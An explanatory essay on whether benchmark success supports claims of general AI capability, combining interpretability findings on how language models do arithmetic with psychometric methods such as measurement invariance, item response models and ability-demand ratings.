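# Testing claims of general AI capability through the invariance of internal representations

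## What a generalization claim says, and what one mechanism or many would mean

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It can translate, write programs and do arithmetic, and researchers measure how well it does each of these with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's success rate is the share of questions it answers correctly. When success rates are high across many benchmarks, people tend to conclude that the model has a general capability, such as reasoning or arithmetic. This is a generalization claim, which extends a conclusion from the tested inputs to a wider range of untested ones, on the grounds that the same ability covers both.

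That ground may be false. A model may use one internal process for every case or many processes that each cover a few, and its success rate on the test can be the same either way. Two fields have methods relevant to distinguishing these possibilities. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a test for whether an exam or questionnaire measures the same thing in different groups of people. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, examines the numbers inside a network and changes them to see the effect. Combining them means asking whether a model's internal handling of a task stays the same when the task's language, wording or format changes.

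### Three senses of "it generalizes"

The oldest sense of generalization is success on new items of the same kind. Researchers shuffle a collection of examples, train a model on one part and test it on the rest, so the test items are new but come from the same source. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) and described this random split as the usual test for decades. On GLUE, a suite of language tasks from 2018, scores rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, other researchers kept finding models that had excellent scores on random splits but failed on text from another domain, on longer sequences, or on a slightly different formulation of the same problem.

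The claim that a model succeeds under changed conditions is stronger. Conditions are the settings across which someone compares a capability, such as languages, task variants or prompt formats. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a way to test this claim. The researchers trained models on abstract rules in which tokens (the words or word fragments that language models process) filled certain roles, and they varied how firmly the training data tied particular tokens to particular roles. They then reversed the assignments, which should cause wrong answers if a model had only learned which token usually goes where, but should not affect a model that had learned the rule. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, models failed the reversed test if training had always tied each token to its role. Models with a larger vocabulary passed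 no matter how strong the tie had been.

Even a very slight change in conditions can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. A benchmark designer would probably not think to list "the answer is 29" as a separate condition. The blogger shash42 concludes in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that generalization is a matter of degree, namely how far a model can extrapolate correctly from what it has seen. That seems right, and it means that "the model generalizes" is not a definite claim until someone specifies the range.

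People also use the word for something behind the scores, one ability that explains success both on new items and under new conditions. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, state the difference formally. Let f(t) be a model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1. Breadth of performance, which they call generality, is the average of f(t) over all tasks in the environment. The view they call realism adds that the model has a hidden property I, a list of k numbers, and that f(t) = gₜ(I), with a separate function gₜ for each task. They accept generality and reject realism. But the realist formula rules out very little without a limit on k. If k can be as large as the number of tasks, I can simply be the list of scores, and every model fits. The claim has content only if the same few numbers must explain performance across many tasks.

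An ability in this sense is hard to test. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. A model may likewise fail because it cannot produce the required answer format. So a single success or failure is not enough to determine whether a model has an ability.

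### Addition done three ways

A stored table with 10,000 entries can give the correct sum for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. So can the algorithm that children learn at school, which adds the last digits, carries a one if necessary, and moves left. A large enough set of partial rules of thumb could do it too. One rule might favor even answers when both numbers are even, another might favor answers between 150 and 180 when the inputs are of a certain size, and the answer with the most support wins. No test limited to these sums can tell the three methods apart. When a sum includes a number above 99, such as 100 + 5, the table has no entry, the algorithm still works, and the rules of thumb do well or badly depending on which of them still apply.

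Researchers have reported at least two of these in real networks. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) gives a clear example of an algorithm. It reports on 46 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained to do arithmetic on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Many of them passed 99.999% accuracy, and interventions on their internals indicated that they carry out an exact algorithm. They can solve 5555555555 + 4444444448, where a carry has to pass through every column.

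General-purpose models look messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that Llama3-8B, an open model with no special training in arithmetic, does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb, rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized table.

### Activations, probes, interventions and circuits

Nikankin and colleagues used most of the standard interpretability tools to reach that result. Their running example, 226 − 68, is convenient for explaining those tools.

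When the model receives "226 − 68 =", it turns each of the four tokens into a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which mainly move information between token positions, and a block of artificial neurons, which transforms the information at each position (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Both add their results to the list at each position. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, and a pattern in them that carries information, such as the size of the first operand, is a representation. Different layers can handle different steps of a calculation. In small two-layer models, Kruthoff (2024, *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*) found that the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, while the second works out which columns need a carried one and then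 adds it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position to pick the answer out of 1,000 candidates. The probes were accurate only at the final position, from layer 16 on. This shows where the answer is available but not that the network uses what the probe reads, since activations can contain information that has no effect on the output.

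Researchers intervene on the activations to find out what the network uses. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on another prompt, such as 21 + 17, and saved its activations. Then they ran 226 − 68 again, but replaced one component's activation with the saved one. If 158 becomes less probable, or 38 more probable, the component matters. A swap like this is called an interchange intervention when the researcher has a hypothesis that predicts how the output should change.

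A circuit consists of the components that matter and the connections between them. To check their circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activation of everything outside it with an average value and measured how much of the model's behavior remained. This measure, called faithfulness, averaged 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of answers in that range. It cannot distinguish 158 from 168, so other neurons have to narrow the choice. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind.

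### One or many depends on the level of description

Counting mechanisms requires choosing a level at which to describe them. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels, which Ku and colleagues apply to language models. The computational level is the problem being solved, such as adding two numbers. The algorithmic level is the representations and steps used to solve it, such as carrying, and the implementation level is the weights and units that realize them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats the levels as linked by many-to-one maps, since many physical states can realize one algorithm and many algorithms can compute one function. Two systems that match at one level therefore also match at the levels above it, but they may differ at the levels below.

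Two conditions may therefore share an algorithm without sharing components. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) come close to demonstrating this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five small models from the open Pythia family a copying task, where the right continuation of A B C D … A B C is D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text, and used an automatic search to extract 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections. Yet activations from one condition worked in place of those from another, and in all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Some of the apparent difference came from the search itself, which returned different circuits even when repeated on tokens of the same frequency. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) likewise reports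 several faithful circuits with very little overlap for a single capability, so a difference in components is poor evidence for a difference in algorithm.

Shared components are also weak evidence of a shared algorithm. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines an attention head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the prompt asks for a country's capital, the head's output decodes to words like "cities". When the prompt asks which company makes a product, it decodes to words like "companies". The head has the same weights in both tasks, but its activations differ, so later components receive different input. A researcher who only counted shared heads would record this as overlap.

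Llama's arithmetic can be described as one mechanism or as several. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 (August is the eighth month) to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers transplanted activations from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the addition for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours, so these tasks share one mechanism. But the neurons fall into clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for a different period. A period of 2 gives whether the sum is odd or even, and a period of 10 gives its last digit. The shared mechanism is therefore a set of partial calculations, somewhat similar to the rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues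 found. The comparison is loose because the two studies used neighboring releases of Llama and different prompts, but their findings probably conflict less than their titles suggest.

The question of whether a language model uses one mechanism or many also becomes empty if the level of description is too broad, where everything the model does is next-token prediction, or too fine, where every prompt has its own activations and nothing is shared. The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the general point with a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. Explaining its success through nerves and muscles requires a separate account for each set of conditions, while explaining it through the squirrel's representations of its goal and surroundings gives one account that covers them all and is still informative. For language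 models, a reasonable middle level is the causal role a mechanism plays. A mechanism is then shared if it plays the same causal role in every condition being compared, regardless of which neurons carry it out.

### Within one model and between models

Testing whether Llama adds months the way it adds numbers means comparing conditions within one model. Whether Llama and another model add in the same way is a separate question that is harder to state. Within one model, an attention head is the same object whatever the prompt, so a researcher can move its activations from one prompt to another and only has to find out what the head does in each. There is no such built-in correspondence between the heads of two models, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

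Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which circuits in two models might correspond: their function, their position in the network, when they develop during training, their relations to other components, and their place in the space of possible weights. Circuits can correspond in some of these respects but not others. Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes. These heads tended to emerge at about the same time, around 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably more.

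The level of abstraction also affects whether we count one mechanism or many. Researchers who trained small networks on modular addition (adding and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face) had described two algorithms, one that adds angles on a circle and one that averages points on it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract procedure.

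Two models could each use a single mechanism for every kind of addition, even if those mechanisms differ between the models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports something similar in models of about a billion parameters, where different model families implement the same capability in different ways. Such differences between models are not evidence against the claim that any one of them generalizes.

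### Three standards for a generalization claim

Researchers disagree about what a generalization claim asserts, so they hold such claims to different standards. Under a performance standard, which Dhar and colleagues adopt, success across a wide and varied set of tasks is enough. It makes no difference whether the model uses a lookup table or an algorithm, as long as the tests cover the relevant range.

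A measurement standard also requires that scores mean the same thing in every condition. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends validity theory, which psychometricians developed for inferring hidden traits from test scores, as a guide to testing language models. The relevant requirement is measurement invariance, which means roughly that scores should not depend on the condition when ability is equal. A standard of shared mechanism requires more direct evidence, from interventions showing that the same internal process plays the same role in each condition. Even what we ordinarily call one task can fail this standard. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that variants of a single task can rely on different mechanisms.

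A shared mechanism can also exist where performance is poor. Llama-3.1-8B often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted activations from months questions the model had answered incorrectly into plain addition prompts, the model produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. This is a gap in what the model can do by the performance standard, but the addition still carries over by the standard of shared mechanism. Knowing that might help a researcher predict how the model will handle some other unit of time.

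## The view that performance across varied tests is enough

The simplest argument for the performance standard is that people rely on outputs, so they need evidence about outputs. Someone who uses a language model to translate contracts needs correct translations, and it makes no difference to her whether one mechanism produced all of them or a hundred mechanisms each handled one type of clause.

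In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin define capability in a way that fits this argument. According to the summary in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), they hold that a system has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The definition requires reliability but does not specify how the system must succeed.

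We also judge other people mostly by what they can do. Writing for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes a *Nature* commentary in which Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They look for breadth across domains and depth within each. They cite increasingly demanding evidence, from ordinary conversation to olympiad medals, and do not require a humanlike architecture. Bergen adds that we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. If we had to wait for one, we could say very little about what any current model can do.

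There is also a practical argument for testing only performance. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with people on ten faculties, such as attention and reasoning. They deliberately measure what a system accomplishes without taking a position on how. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, and outsiders cannot easily separate a deployed model from its tools and instructions, so Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. But someone who only needs the right sum has no reason to care whether a calculator produced it.

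The same reasoning applies to mechanisms inside the network. A table of 10,000 sums works perfectly for anyone who only adds numbers below 100, and rules of thumb work just as well if together they cover every case. A single shared mechanism is not necessarily safer either, because an error in it could cause wrong answers about sums, months and weekdays at once, while an error in one table entry affects only one sum.

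### Broader, newer and harder tests

The table's perfect record below 100 could mislead someone who needs 100 + 5. A supporter of the performance standard can reply that we should include 100 + 5 in the test. We can turn any definite suspicion about where a mechanism stops working into a test item. If a suspicion has no consequences for any possible item, users need not worry about it.

Burnell and colleagues build several such precautions into their protocol. They want private items that a model cannot have seen in training and tasks that people find easy but AI systems find hard. They also want each faculty tested in several formats, because quirks of a format can raise or lower scores. When models solve nearly everything on a test, evaluators can write harder items.

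This reply works for suspicions that someone already has, but it does not help with inputs that nobody thought of, which users constantly supply. Defenders of the performance view therefore need a way to predict success on untested inputs.

### Rating what an item demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, April 1, 2026) presents ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that describes test items and models on the same scales.

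The researchers began with 18 rubrics, or scoring guides, for what a test item demands. Some cover cognitive abilities such as attention and reasoning, others cover fields of knowledge, and a few cover other features, such as how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person. Each rubric has levels from 0 to 5. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* gives the example of a simple math question, which might rate 1 on formal knowledge, while a question that requires advanced expertise could rate 5. The researchers applied the rubrics to about 16,000 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, producing roughly 290,000 ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that a language model does the rating and returns one number per rubric and prompt. This takes fairly little work, since judging how hard a web page would be to build is easier than building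 it.

Next, the researchers ran 15 language models on the items. For each model and each ability, they plotted success rate against demand level. A model's score on an ability is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, and its 18 scores together are its ability profile. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that newer models generally did better than older ones, but not on every ability. Knowledge scores depended strongly on model size and training. Models trained to reason at length had clear gains in logic, abstraction and social inference.

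Earlier researchers had tried to derive the list of abilities from data, using factor analysis and similar methods to look for a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores. One study of language models found three factors, another found one, and a third found two. The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of models. If all or none of the models in a sample have a given ability, that ability causes no differences between them, so the analysis cannot detect it. The choice of tests also matters, because the analysis can only find abilities that the tests require.

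Fixing the abilities in advance avoids this problem, but it does not show that a model contains 18 separate abilities. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a secondary author of the paper writes that 11 broader dimensions predict about as well, and the team kept 18 because they explain more. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of dimensions matters little as long as someone checks how well they predict. A profile is best understood as a summary of behavior, which is all the performance standard requires.

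### How well the ratings predict success

The researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict results on single items. It learned from the items' demand ratings and the record of which items a model had solved. They scored its predictions by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

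The ADeLe Team reports two results for each model: one for new items from tasks that the classifier had seen in training, and one for items from tasks it had not seen. These five models include the highest and lowest score in each column:

| Model | New items, seen tasks | Items from unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.853 | 0.809 |
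| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.781 | 0.732 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.775 | 0.745 |

Across all 15 models, the average AUROC falls only from about 0.82 on seen tasks to 0.80 on unseen tasks. This small loss is the best evidence in this debate that behavior alone can support predictions about new tasks. Microsoft's articles report about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but that figure is probably the AUROC for seen tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are right, and on unseen tasks the AUROC for both models is closer to 0.85.

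The researchers also compared the random forest with a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success. On unfamiliar material, the forest's AUROC was only marginally higher, though the difference was statistically significant, and its calibration was much better. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the items it gives a 70% chance of success turn out to be successes. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.022 for the forest and 0.075 for the fine-tuned model. So the 18 ratings add little to the ranking of items, but they make the probabilities more trustworthy, which is important to someone deciding whether to give a task to a model.

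Results are weaker in a study that left out entire benchmarks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tried to predict how hard tasks are from their features alone, across 17 benchmarks. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.399 when the training data included similar tasks, but only 0.225 when the benchmark was new. These numbers are not comparable with AUROC, and the study predicts a task's difficulty rather than one model's success. Leaving out a benchmark is probably a harder test than leaving out a task, and it is closer to what happens when people find a new use for a model.

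Demand ratings may also settle some disputes about generalization without examining the model's internals. Some studies find that language models reason well, and others find that they break down. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on tests with low demands and below 15% on tests with high ones. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) says both sides are partially right, because their tests required different levels of the same abilities. A model that fails the harder test may simply have reached the limit of its abilities.

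This explanation probably covers many cases, but not GPT-4's trouble with counting letters. The rubrics would presumably rate lists of 29 and 30 letters almost the same, so the difference in accuracy would appear only as prediction error.

The 15 models are also old by now. The team first released the method in March 2025 and acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. It is calling for new versions of the scales.

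### Generality without ability scores

Dhar and colleagues defend the performance standard without using ability scores. They measure average performance over an environment of tasks, weighting each task by how likely it is to come up. In their thought experiment, three engineers each design a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports, but the sports require incompatible designs. The third optimizes the average over all three and succeeds. The example partly assumes its conclusion, since it stipulates that no common trait is enough for all three sports. But it shows that someone can aim for broad performance without believing in a hidden trait.

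Dhar and colleagues also consider how success varies with difficulty, because an average can conceal a lot. Suppose that tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 4. Model A solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, while model B solves half of the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but A is easier to rely on, because a user who knows how hard a task is also knows whether A will solve it. Dhar and colleagues therefore measure generality as 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes over difficulty, where the spread resembles a standard deviation. This gives 1.22 for A and 0.61 for B.

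But the measure only makes sense for models of similar overall ability. One model gets 0.43, the lowest of the three values, even though it solves every task up to difficulty 4. Reliability in this sense therefore has to be reported together with the average.

### The bound and its sampling assumption

Dhar and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for testing on many tasks. An evaluator draws n tasks at random from the environment and tests m items from each. Let δ be the accepted risk that the bound fails, and let C measure the complexity of the class of models under consideration. Up to a constant factor, the gap between the measured average error and the true average over the environment is then at most

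√((C + ln(n/δ)) / m) + √((C + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The first term is the uncertainty about each task's score, which shrinks as the evaluator adds items to each task. The second comes from which tasks happened to be chosen, and only adding more tasks can reduce it.

They then state a much tighter bound, in which the error shrinks with √(nm), the square root of the total number of items. This does not follow, because a sum of two positive terms cannot be smaller than the larger one. With 63 tasks of 250 items each, about the size of the ADeLe collection, the two terms are about 0.06 and 0.13, ignoring C and the logarithms, while the tighter formula gives 0.008. The faster rate fits a more modest claim about average performance on those same 63 tasks. For a claim about the whole environment, even a million more items per task would leave the 0.13 unchanged. The corrected bound is still a good argument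 for testing on many tasks, arguably a better one than the original.

Both versions assume that the evaluator draws tasks independently from the environment that the claim is about. Benchmark designers rarely do anything like this. The ADeLe items come from existing benchmarks, whose designers chose tasks for their own purposes. Nobody has a list of everything people will ask of a language model, let alone the probability of each request. Without independent sampling from that environment, the second term does not measure how far the tested tasks differ from the rest.

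### Defining the range and representing it

Dhar and colleagues write that their approach requires "only" a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of evaluation, but this is a demanding requirement. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists the statistical conditions that AI researchers usually recognize: a random or at least representative sample of items, independence of the items from the models tested, and enough items. It adds that evaluators need a theoretical justification for their choice of tasks and items, and for what they count as an error.

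Existing benchmarks often fall short of this. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchBrowser* that a poetry benchmark may never test for haikus, so a model can score high and still fail at the kind of poem a user wants. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to measure with those that their items actually measure, and found no overlap for nine of them. Others leave out part of the range of difficulty. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, contains only questions of medium difficulty.

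A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the test. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They find it reasonable to infer that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much less reasonable to infer that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. An evaluator can check the first inference by drawing questions from the textbook at random. There is no such list of questions for "mathematical reasoning", so someone has to decide what it includes before any sample can represent it.

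## How psychometrics tests whether scores mean the same thing in different groups

Suppose an evaluator picks a fair sample of math problems and has them translated into Swahili. A model solves 80% in English and 60% in Swahili. The model may be worse at math in Swahili, or the translation may have made some problems harder, even for Swahili speakers who are good at math. Equal success rates would not prove equal ability either, because an easier translation could hide a gap. Schools have the same problem when they give one exam in several languages, and psychometricians have a standard way to test for it.

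### Meredith's definition

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, introduce the method to AI researchers. They start from a definition that the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993. Let X be a score and F its distribution, meaning the probability of scoring at or below each possible value. Measurement invariance holds if

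F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait).

The vertical bar means "given". If we already know how much of the trait someone has, learning their group should not change how likely we think they are to get any particular score. The groups may still have different average scores, as long as differences in the trait account for the gap.

For language models, conditions such as languages or prompt formats serve as the groups. A person normally takes an exam in one language, but a model can take it in all of them, so each "group" may contain the same models. We still cannot assume that ability is equal across conditions, since a model may really be better at math in English.

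Psychometricians cannot check the definition directly because nobody can observe the trait. Instead, they assume some relation between the trait and the answers, and then check whether that relation is the same in each group.

### Three items and two groups

The usual choice is the linear factor model, which has this form for each item:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the trait. The intercept α is the expected score of someone whose trait level is 0. The loading λ is how much the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error ε contains everything else that affects the answer, and its variance is called the residual variance.

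Suppose a test has three items, with intercepts of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 and loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Two groups take it, and the average ability in both is 0. In group A, the average score on each item equals the item's intercept, so the mean item score is 2.5. In group B, a poor translation makes the third item harder and lowers the item's intercept from 3.0 to 2.4. Group B's mean item score is then (2.0 + 2.5 + 2.4) / 3 = 2.3, which is 0.2 lower than group A's, although the groups are equally able on average. Since the average loading is 0.8, someone who assumed that the items work the same way in both groups would conclude that group B is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 units less able.

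A changed loading causes a different kind of error, one that depends on a person's trait level. If the third item's loading in group B is 0.3 instead of 0.6, and its intercept is unchanged, both groups have a mean item score of 2.5, so comparing the means does not reveal the error. But someone in group B with a trait level of 2 scores 0.6 points lower on that item than a member of group A with the same trait level, while someone in group B with a trait level of −2 scores 0.6 points higher.

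### Four levels of invariance

Psychometricians therefore test for invariance in steps, each of which requires more to be equal.

| Level | What is equal across groups | What one may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | The structure, but no numbers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How much the trait varies within each group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' average trait levels |
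| Strict | Also the residual variances | How much the observed scores vary |

In the example, the lowered intercept violates scalar invariance but not metric invariance, and the halved loading violates both.

Most researchers stop at the scalar level, because it guarantees that equally able people have the same expected score. Meredith thought that comparing individuals requires strict invariance. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that even this may not be enough if someone compares people by their total scores. A total score contains some error, so the best estimate of a person's trait lies somewhere between what her score suggests and the average of her group. Two people with the same score but from groups with different averages therefore have different expected trait levels. If C is the trait level that the score alone suggests, measured from the reference group's average,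 the difference is

κ(1 − ω₂) + (ω₂ − ω₁)C,

where κ is the second group's average trait level minus the first's, and ω₁ and ω₂ are the shares of score variance that the trait explains in the two groups.

The difference is often small. In Sočan's example, people with more education averaged 0.342 units higher on a resilience questionnaire, and the trait explained 78.8% of the variance in their scores. For someone who scores at the less educated group's average, C is 0, so the difference is 0.342 × 0.212, or about 0.07 units. The same reasoning applies to two models with the same benchmark score, one from a developer whose models are usually strong and the other from one whose models are usually weak. The difference should hardly matter on a long and reliable benchmark.

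### Comparing nested models

Each level adds restrictions to the one before, so the statistical models are nested. Researchers fit them in order and check how much worse the fit becomes at each step. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) does this for 4,649 boys and 4,842 girls who answered six items on two traits, identity and self-efficacy:

| Model | χ² | Degrees of freedom | CFI |
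|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 262.4 | 16 | .993 |
| Metric | 275.9 | 20 | .992 |
| Scalar | 422.0 | 24 | .988 |

The χ² statistic measures the misfit between the model and the data. The scalar step sets six pairs of intercepts equal but lets the girls' two trait averages differ from the boys', so it adds a net four restrictions. If the intercepts were equal, χ² would rise by about 4, and by more than 9.5 only one time in twenty. It rose by 146, so the test clearly rejects equal intercepts. The metric step raised χ² by 13.5, so the test rejects that step's restrictions too.

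With more than 9,000 respondents, however, the χ² test detects differences too small to matter. Many researchers therefore use the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better a model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. Under a common rule from Cheung and Rensvold, described in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), the added restrictions are probably false if CFI falls by more than 0.01 from one model to the next. For the boys and girls, the scalar step lowered CFI by only 0.004, so the data pass this rule even though they fail the χ² test.

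A set of simulated answers failed more clearly. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a language model to answer a questionnaire in the role of various men and women. CFI was .954 at the configural level, .953 at the metric level and .932 at the scalar level. The drop of .021 from metric to scalar is about twice what the rule allows. Requiring equal residual variances as well lowered CFI by only another .001.

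In the scalar model, the girls' average was 0.18 units lower on identity and 0.23 lower on self-efficacy. A user of the scores would want to know how much those gaps change when the model allows some intercepts to differ, and neither the χ² rule nor the CFI rule measures that.

### Fixing the scale and choosing anchors

A hidden trait has no natural unit or zero point. If we double everyone's trait level and halve all the loadings, the model predicts the same scores. So we can compare loadings between groups only if both groups use the same unit. Researchers usually set the trait's average to 0 and its variance to 1 in one reference group, such as the boys in the example above. They can then estimate the other group's variance once the loadings are set equal, and its average once the intercepts are set equal.

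The zero point causes more trouble than the unit. In the three-item example, group A's average scores are 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and group B's are 2.0, 2.5 and 2.4. I stipulated that the groups were equally able, but a researcher would have only the scores.

If she assumes that the first two items work the same way in both groups, she concludes that the groups are equally able and that the third item is harder for group B. If she instead assumes that the third item works the same way, she concludes that group B is one unit less able (0.6 points divided by a loading of 0.6) and that the first two items are easier for group B by 1.0 and 0.8 points. Both accounts fit the averages perfectly.

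Anchor items are the items a researcher assumes to be unchanged, and here the choice of anchor items determines the conclusion. The first account seems more natural because it involves one changed item rather than two, but that is a reason to prefer it only if translation leaves most items unchanged.

Some biases are undetectable with any choice of anchors. If the translation had lowered group B's averages by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 points, the scores would look exactly as if group B were one unit less able. An invariance test finds items that behave differently from the others, so it misses a disadvantage that affects every item in proportion to its loading. This is a realistic worry for language models, since an awkward answer format can lower a model's score on every item.

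When only some items fail, researchers often accept partial invariance. They keep the loadings and intercepts of the anchor items equal across groups, let those of the other items differ, and then compare the groups. In the example, this gives the right answer if the third item is the one allowed to differ. With many groups, however, the comparison of English with German may depend on different items than the comparison of English with Swahili.

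### Item response models and differential item functioning

Most benchmark items are either right or wrong, and a linear model can predict a probability above 1 for a very able test taker. Item response models avoid this by using an S-shaped curve. In the most common version with three parameters per item, the probability of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test taker's ability. The difficulty b moves the curve left or right, and the discrimination a determines how steep it is, which is to say how sharply the item separates strong from weak test takers. The guessing parameter c is the success rate of someone with very little ability, around 0.25 on a question with four options. A two-parameter model leaves out guessing, and a one-parameter model also gives all items the same discrimination.

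An item's discrimination in item response theory corresponds to its loading in factor analysis, and its difficulty corresponds roughly to its intercept. An item shows differential item functioning, or DIF, if it is harder or easier for members of one group than for equally able members of another. According to Thissen, in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, the absence of DIF is equivalent to invariance in factor analysis. The two fields developed the same idea separately.

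Groups can differ in their success rates on an item without DIF, because they may differ in ability. Suppose strong models pass an item 95% of the time and weak models 45% of the time, whoever made them. If 90% of developer A's models are strong but only 30% of developer B's are, A's models will pass 90% of the time and B's 60%, even though the item is equally hard for equally strong models from either developer. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this reasoning to 81 models and 398 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that models should refuse. It uses the Mantel-Haenszel method, which sorts the models into bands by their estimated tendency to refuse and compares developers only within a band.

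Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, criticize as only partially true the general belief that scalar invariance is enough for comparing both estimated traits and observed averages on right-or-wrong items. To see why, suppose that a model answers correctly whenever some underlying quantity exceeds a threshold, and that this quantity is on average one unit above the threshold. The model is right 84% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but only 69% of the time if the standard deviation is 2, even though its ability, the loading and the threshold are the same. A prompt format that only made a model's answers more erratic could lower its success rate in this way.

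### Why passing the test does not establish equality

An invariance test assumes that the parameters are equal and looks for evidence against this, which it will rarely find if there are few test takers. Suppose that researchers test 10 models in each group on the item whose intercept is 0.6 lower in group B, that all the models are equally able, and that scores vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of about 0.45, so an observed difference must be at least 0.88 to be significant. The researchers will miss the real difference of 0.6 about 73% of the time. With 5,000 test takers per group, an observed difference of 0.04 would be significant.

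An equivalence test requires researchers to show that any difference between the intercepts is too small to matter. They choose a threshold, say 0.2 points, and conclude that the intercepts are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. This takes at least 136 models per group, even if the observed difference is exactly zero. A small study can easily pass the usual test, which only requires that no significant difference be found.

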